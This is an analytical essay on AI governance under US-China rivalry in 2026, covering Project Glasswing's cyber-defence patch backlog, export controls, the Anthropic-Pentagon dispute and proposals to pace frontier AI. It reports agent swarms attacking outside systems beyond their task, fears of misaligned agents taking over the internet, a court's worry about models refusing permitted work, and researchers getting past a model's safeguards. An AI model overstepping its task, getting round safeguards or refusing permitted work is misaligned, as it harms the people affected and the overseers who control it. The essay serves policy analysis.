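The discussions had lasted 13 years, during which Russia annexed Crimea and then invaded the rest of Ukraine. Any major military power could have blocked the decision, because the conference works by consensus. Hostility therefore didn't prevent the governments from starting to draft, but they had not yet given anything up, and a government that dislikes the text can still block it or refuse to sign. Hostility was also only one cause of the delay. Armies want these weapons far more than they wanted blinding lasers, and an inspector can't easily tell whether a drone will wait for a human order.

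Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions two days earlier. Their meeting may have made it easier for both delegations to accept the UN decision. The timing alone doesn't prove this, and 13 years of discussion had also prepared the delegations for the decision.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham then made a broader proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain is seeking an agreement that includes them without waiting for them to be on good terms.

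The proposed disclosure of incidents could let the United States and China adopt the same definition of a serious incident without either appearing to accept the other's rules, provided many countries agreed on that definition. That isn't possible through the channel between Washington and Beijing. Independent checks would be harder because they give outsiders access to valuable systems.

The compact is still only a proposal, and its most immediate obstacle is US opposition to global regulation that could constrain AI. Trump stated that opposition at the summit in Shenzhen, where he also called Xi his friend and Xi asked for more coordination on safety. Better relations between the two countries would not remove the obstacle, because Trump opposes the rules themselves.

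## Protective technology under rivalry: the case of cyber defence

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. This makes cyber defence in 2026 a good test of differential technological development, the attempt to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The best-known effort of this kind did not need China's agreement, although Chinese companies largely determined how much time it had.

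### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they and the partners could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company admitted about 150 more organisations in June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government.

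The model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found another in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

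Restricting the model delayed its misuse, and early access sped up repairs. Anthropic could do both without a treaty, but it couldn't stop anyone else from building a similar model.

### The head start and the repair queue

Early access protects a program only if its users receive the repair before attackers get a comparable model. The project's success therefore depends on how long the defenders' head start lasts and how long it takes to confirm the flaws they find, fix them and install the fixes.

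The head start depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best restricted ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured the lag in July 2026 at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate. The lag behind Mythos Preview was probably 4 or 5 months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

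Fixing one serious flaw took two weeks on average in the project's early months, which is well within the head start. The problem is the queue. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In November, seven months after the launch, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. At that pace, clearing the queue would take

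$$\frac{4866}{217/7} \approx 157 \text{ months},$$

or about 13 years. To finish in six months, maintainers would have to work 26 times faster.

This is too pessimistic, because maintainers often fix a flaw without the ledger marking it as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the ledger with the wider count on Anthropic's dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched ones. The number of patches in May was 97, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so maintainers were patching about 99 a month. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions:

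| Assumption | Reports waiting | Fixes per month | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger count | 4,866 | 31 | 13 years |
| All known patches count | 4,458 | 99 | 3 years 9 months |
| All known patches count, and half the reports need no fix | 2,229 | 99 | 23 months |
| The same, with fixing three times as fast | 2,229 | 297 | 7.5 months |

Even the last case slightly exceeds the head start. It is plausible that half the reports need no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers directly, without this independent check.

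Tripling the pace of repairs would be harder. AI can write patches, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models rarely fixed a flaw completely without also changing how the program behaved. They tested only six flaws, chosen for their complexity, and newer models may do better. Checking candidate flaws is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates.

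The calculation also leaves out the software that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair themselves. Companies fixing their own code don't have to wait for volunteers, and in three weeks they used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The backlog is therefore probably worst in open-source software, and much commercial software may have been repaired in time.

The defenders' head start can help even if it ends before maintainers have patched every reported flaw. They had patched about an eighth of the flaws by November, and if they began with the most dangerous ones, they may have removed much more than an eighth of the risk.

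A published patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was and users remain exposed until they install the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each, though preparing and testing the attacks had cost more than $100,000. Its fastest attack took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed. Once attackers have a model like this, how quickly fixes reach users matters more than how many fixes maintainers write.

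Each generation of models also gives defenders a new head start. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) shows an open-weight Chinese model from the autumn matching an American one from June. Defenders with the newest models are therefore still several months ahead. But each new model also adds to the backlog of candidate flaws, and Anthropic's list grew by almost 12,000 between early September and early November.

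### More repairs and more attacks

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded that year, more than double the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them. Because the total has doubled while that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled.

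AI-assisted attacks increased too. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to restricted ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

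The attacks rose soon after GLM-5.3 came out, which suggests the head start was real and ended when open models caught up. The timing doesn't show whether the repairs made in the meantime reduced the damage. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or had never built it. If the National Cyber Security Centre is right that basic precautions would have stopped most of the attacks, many attackers didn't need the kind of flaw Glasswing was repairing.

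Data on the repaired flaws are ambiguous as well. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws that Anthropic helped to discover, only two of which attackers are known to have exploited. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attacks would also be rare if the patches had worked.

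Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends his earlier view that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents but no collapse, and pointed out that little had visibly changed a month after the release of GLM-5.3. He became less confident in October, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws, and now expects an expensive period of adjustment. If he is right, the head start saved money and trouble, but there would have been no catastrophe without it.

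A better test would compare how often attackers exploited software that autumn from the about 50 organisations that got access in April and the about 150 that got it in June. The early group's software is probably a more attractive target, so researchers would need to compare similar products, but this would still be much more informative than the total number of attacks.

### How hostility changes cyber defence

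Governments that fear a rival tend to spend more on cyber defence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese government hackers had used autonomous AI against government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August, and urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen, a defence contractor that would profit from such an effort, wants faster development of offence as well as defence. Hostility can therefore increase spending on defence without putting it ahead of offence.

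Rivalry also affects who gets early access to the model. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners are American organisations. Anthropic planned to expand the project with American and allied governments, and described the model as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Chinese users still benefit when maintainers repair Linux or curl, because everyone runs the same code. They benefit much less from repairs to American companies' private systems, and software written mainly for the Chinese market may receive no help.

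The project poses a security dilemma because it might not look purely defensive to Beijing. An American company has a model that found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system, and it has discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Chinese officials can't see whether every flaw is reported to the people who can repair it.

Anthropic's ledger could help a little. For each finding it contains a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets others check that the details Anthropic later publishes haven't been altered. But by November the ledger covered only 7,349 of almost 38,000 candidate findings, and it can't prove that nobody passed a flaw to an intelligence agency first.

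The suspicion has some basis, because governments keep flaws secret to use against their enemies. The US National Security Agency knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before warning the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Machines with the patch were safe, but many people hadn't installed it.

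The more a government expects to need such tools, the stronger its reason to keep flaws to itself. AI may weaken that reason somewhat by making flaws harder to keep secret. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, and attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws first. Part of the jump could come from a delayed update of the records. Still, if rivals find the same flaws within months, a government that keeps one secret gains little and leaves its own country exposed.

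Hostility also gives a rival more reason to steal the restricted model, which would end the head start immediately. If the chance of theft is 5% each month, a six-month head start has a 26% chance of ending early. At 15% a month, the chance is 62%. A company can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access, but then fewer organisations could use it to repair their software.

### Export controls

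Export controls are the main way a state can delay a rival without its consent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened the rules at times as well as tightened them. Without enough of these chips, Chinese companies take longer to train powerful models and can run fewer copies.

Smuggling weakens the controls, and Scher and colleagues estimate that it has probably brought at least 100,000 H100 chips into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Smuggled chips cost more and are harder to collect in large numbers, so the controls can still slow China down despite the smuggling.

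Some evidence suggests that controls delay rivals. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the Chinese model scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A shortage of chips could plausibly explain part of this gap. But in AISI's tests, the lag of open-weight models shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. The lag might have shrunk further without them, but nobody has measured by how much.

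Suppose chip controls account for two months of the defenders' head start. At 99 fixes a month, that is enough time for about 200 open-source patches, or 4% of the queue. Doubling the number of maintainers who can repair flaws would produce about 500 extra patches over five months, assuming output also doubles, without restricting China's access to chips. Extra time therefore does much more good when someone also funds the repair work.

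Open-weight models limit how long anyone can delay an attacker. Chip controls affect how soon a company can train a model, but once the company publishes the weights, criminals anywhere can copy them and run the model on a few chips. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with one open Chinese model and $1.19 with another. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting access to powerful models no longer made sense. That was premature, since tests in July still showed a large gap between open and restricted models, but GLM-5.3 arrived only a month later.

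Chinese developers can lengthen the head start themselves. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's developer, Moonshot AI, said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. No treaty required this, which shows that a company in a rival country can have its own reasons for restraint. The reduction may not have been enough, though, given how well the model did in AISI's simulated attacks.

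The main argument against export controls on chips is that they push China to make its own. Chinese chipmakers used to compete with better American products, and now many of their customers have little choice but to buy from them. Something similar happened after 1999, when the United States put satellites under strict arms-export rules. European manufacturers developed satellites without American parts so that China could launch them, and American companies lost business. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than satellite parts, so self-sufficiency will probably take longer this time.

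Whether that matters depends largely on when AI becomes most dangerous. If the critical period is the next two or three years, a delay now is valuable even if China makes excellent chips in 2035. If it is fifteen years away, the United States may be giving up lasting control over China's chip supply for a temporary advantage. Supporters and critics of export controls often disagree about this timing as much as about China.

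Export controls may also make cooperation harder, because a state denied equipment has good reason to think it is in a race. So far they have not prevented modest steps such as the incident channel. They would probably be a bigger obstacle to limits on training, because China would be agreeing to stay behind while the United States restricted its access to chips.

China has begun to control exports too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and its stated aims include preventing misuse. Companies must register exports of these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's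 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Rivalry probably contributed to the Chinese proposal, but the controls could still help defenders everywhere. If Beijing delayed the release of models with strong hacking abilities, it would give American and European companies, as well as its own, a longer head start over attackers. The draft seems unlikely to cause such delays, because it exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. To delay a release, Chinese officials would have to decide that a dangerous open model threatens China more than it helps Chinese companies win customers abroad.

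## How rivalry changes cooperation between AI companies and governments

A government that fears a foreign power has more reason to involve itself in its AI companies' work, but it is also more likely to want speed, secrecy and military help from them.

### What each side can offer

Officials can't easily find out what an AI company plans to train next, what its newest model can do or what went wrong in testing. Governments used to learn about a new model when the public did, unless the company chose to tell them earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual way to change this. Companies would notify the government before a very large training run, explain how they protect the model from theft, report their largest data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later, they might need approval before training or releasing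 a model.

Governments can offer protection from spies in return. The companies' security has been well below the level needed to stop a major state, and Belfield thinks they may need help from their governments' intelligence agencies to reach it. Governments can also negotiate with foreign states, allow competitors to coordinate, and punish companies that break an agreement.

Punishment is especially useful because it works even if companies don't trust each other, as long as they expect it. If two companies in the same country face the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 2 for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other company does. Nobody can fine the United States and China in this way, and a government that badly wants to beat a rival country may not want to fine its own companies for racing.

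In June 2026 rivalry seemed to be affecting cooperation between AI companies and the US government in conflicting ways. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, writes that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too.

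Fear of foreigners can therefore slow the spread of a powerful model. But an order restricting access by nationality does little about accidents, and it would shut out foreign safety researchers.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clearest conflict over military use began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its rules for national security customers, but it still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from the court's opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.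 On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not punish the company outside the disputed contract.

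A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse still expected the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.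 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

Judge Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, which suggests that domestic politics had a lot to do with this. (The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation in its own case.) A government that expects to fight will certainly worry more about a model that refuses orders, but this case doesn't prove that rivalry pushes AI towards war. The administration was also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had to restate the department's position after remarks by the commerce secretary. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly had Anthropic's engineers working on cyber operations.

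Whatever caused the dispute, it makes refusal more expensive for the next company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. One company's refusal also does little to prevent a military use when there are other suppliers. If each of five companies independently had a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only about 8%. A law against the use would bind all five, but the government would have to enforce it while also being their customer.

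### Companies that slow themselves down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the AI industry to slow down. He was alarmed that AI was speeding up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, because it could do so without anyone else's agreement.

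According to an announcement at the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

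*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic really fell six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, it would lose between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China.

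The loss of lead over China is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, using the models they already have. If the estimate is right, the delay gains little time, but the objection that it helps China is also weaker, because the lead barely shrinks. Most of the delay's value would have to come from the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in those weeks, which the estimate doesn't measure.

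A second commitment may buy more time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The forecasts for these waits assume that companies keep them up throughout the period of fastest progress:

| Measure | Forecast | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
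| 14-day wait | Lifland | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. The model relies on a guess about how much AI will speed up research, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

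Amodei has written that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require waiting almost six months with each new model. A year's delay would also use up the whole American lead if Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is right and China didn't slow down. This is why Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years, and that only an agreement with China could provide that time. Amodei seems to think that careful companies could make the risk very small much sooner. How much their plans rely on China therefore depends largely on how long they think alignment will take.

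### Limits that competitors would share

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. They suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

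If a model gives the $i$-th word of a text a probability of $p_i$ before seeing it, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to the model can calculate it in an afternoon, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a model is dangerous.

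Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures and offered to work on the idea. But he argued in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its ability to predict text. SALT I had a similar weakness, since it limited launchers but not warheads. Companies would probably need several measures, including tests of what models can do. Those tests are harder to agree on, though the engineers debating how to measure capability at least want the same kind of limit.

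Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between companies to delay better products looks very much like one. Concern for safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers over its ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will require government support.

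Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Suspicion is reasonable because industries have been accused of this kind of collusion before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. An exemption granted in the name of safety could similarly let a few AI companies delay each other's protective technology or keep new competitors out.

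Some ways around the antitrust problem don't require trusting the companies. Companies can exchange testing methods with much less legal risk than they can agree on release dates, and Congress could impose a limit itself, which wouldn't be an agreement between competitors. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the government protect some voluntary agreements from antitrust claims if they contribute to national defence. An agreement to build something faster would fit that law more easily than an agreement to slow down, so rivalry gives companies legal room to cooperate mainly on speeding up, which is the wrong goal.

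### What Washington has done

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he invited AI companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

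Basu treats the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. If so, shared danger brought the companies and the government together more than rivalry did. However, the accord includes little of what only governments can offer. A company that ignores it faces only embarrassment, which will not always deter one that thinks it is about to lose its lead.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). An intelligence chief is well placed to help companies keep out foreign spies and to judge how advanced China's AI is. The appointment may also mean that the government will treat AI mainly as a national security matter, with more secrecy and less attention to accidents, but one appointment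 is not enough to tell.

By early November Trump was saying that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). His condition reflects the most common political argument against slowing down, which is that China will keep going and so benefit from an American delay. That argument still allows rules that cause little delay, and Trump seems to accept that some rules might meet that test.

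Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | How it differs |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards. |
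| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside companies. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could limit how fast capabilities grow. |

Approval before release would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act deals with that more directly, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. In September Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is roughly right, the strongest measures would start after the danger they are meant for.

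### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

China already regulates the release of AI more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration first. Much of this regulation is about censorship. The rules exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they share the main weakness of an American law on releases.

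Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close links to the government. The commitments include testing their models for dangerous abilities. As with the White House accord, outsiders can hardly check whether the companies keep these promises. Moonshot AI's decision to weaken a model's hacking abilities before releasing it is better evidence of restraint, because the company made its own product less capable.

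The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is a fairly good guide to the position that Chinese companies and officials present to the world. Contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, state research bodies and several foreign experts, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme behind it. It calls for a global AI safety system centred on the United Nations. It blames export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for making countries less able and less willing to cooperate, and says the controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. Companies that want to buy American chips would also have a commercial interest in arguing against the controls.

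Rivalry has also made the Chinese state more protective of its experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The advice makes sense for security, but it keeps home the people who could best discuss AI safety with Americans.

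No Chinese company is known to have challenged China's military in court over the use of its models. Some may still be reluctant to build weapons, but a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company that objected would have strong reasons to do so quietly. American companies are freer to refuse, although the US government's treatment of Anthropic has narrowed the difference.

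How hard China is racing also matters for the American argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster than America does. A country following that plan is competing without relying entirely on reaching superintelligence first. Chinese companies may have different goals, however. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, count Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

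### The race as an argument against regulation

Critics suspect that American companies talk about China mainly to avoid rules at home, and there is some evidence for this. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI later cited competition from China when it asked the government to protect it from state AI laws and to let it train on copyrighted material. Two years after his first testimony, Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. The policies OpenAI said would help the United States compete with China would also save the company money.

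Anthropic's record is mixed in a different way. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should keep their advantage in computing power. The company supports stricter export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. In October Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei said in his November essay that states should be free to go further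 than federal law in most areas.

Supporting a slowdown can also be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Almost any position on China will suit some company's business, so a company's motives are a poor guide to whether its position is right.

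The best reply to the critics is that the rivalry is real whether or not companies exploit it. Chinese open-weight models were only a few months behind the best restricted models in cyber tests this summer, and Anthropic's researchers easily got past the safeguards on one of the Chinese models. If careful developers stopped and others didn't, less careful developers would soon have the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly for this reason. Lifland, who wants a pause, largely accepts the point. He would stop AI research to show China that the United States was serious, but if China refused a deal, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

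The argument that a safety rule would let China catch up is stronger the longer the rule delays American companies. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a new law requires two weeks of extra testing a year. If China kept its present pace and nothing else changed, the lead would last 13 years. A one-year pause would put the United States six months behind. The argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that binds only one country, but a very weak one to testing, incident reports or evaluators inside companies, though politicians often use it against both.

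The argument also assumes that whoever wins will control what they build. Amadori and colleagues call this assumption the main difference between people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control of it. If nobody can control superintelligence, a lead over China is useful only because it allows time to stop and work on controlling it.

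The less careful developer might also be American. By Amodei's own account, American companies are usually only a few months apart, so if one paused alone, another American company would overtake it before a Chinese one did. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Congress could stop companies from gaining an advantage over each other by ignoring such warnings, without waiting for relations with China to improve.
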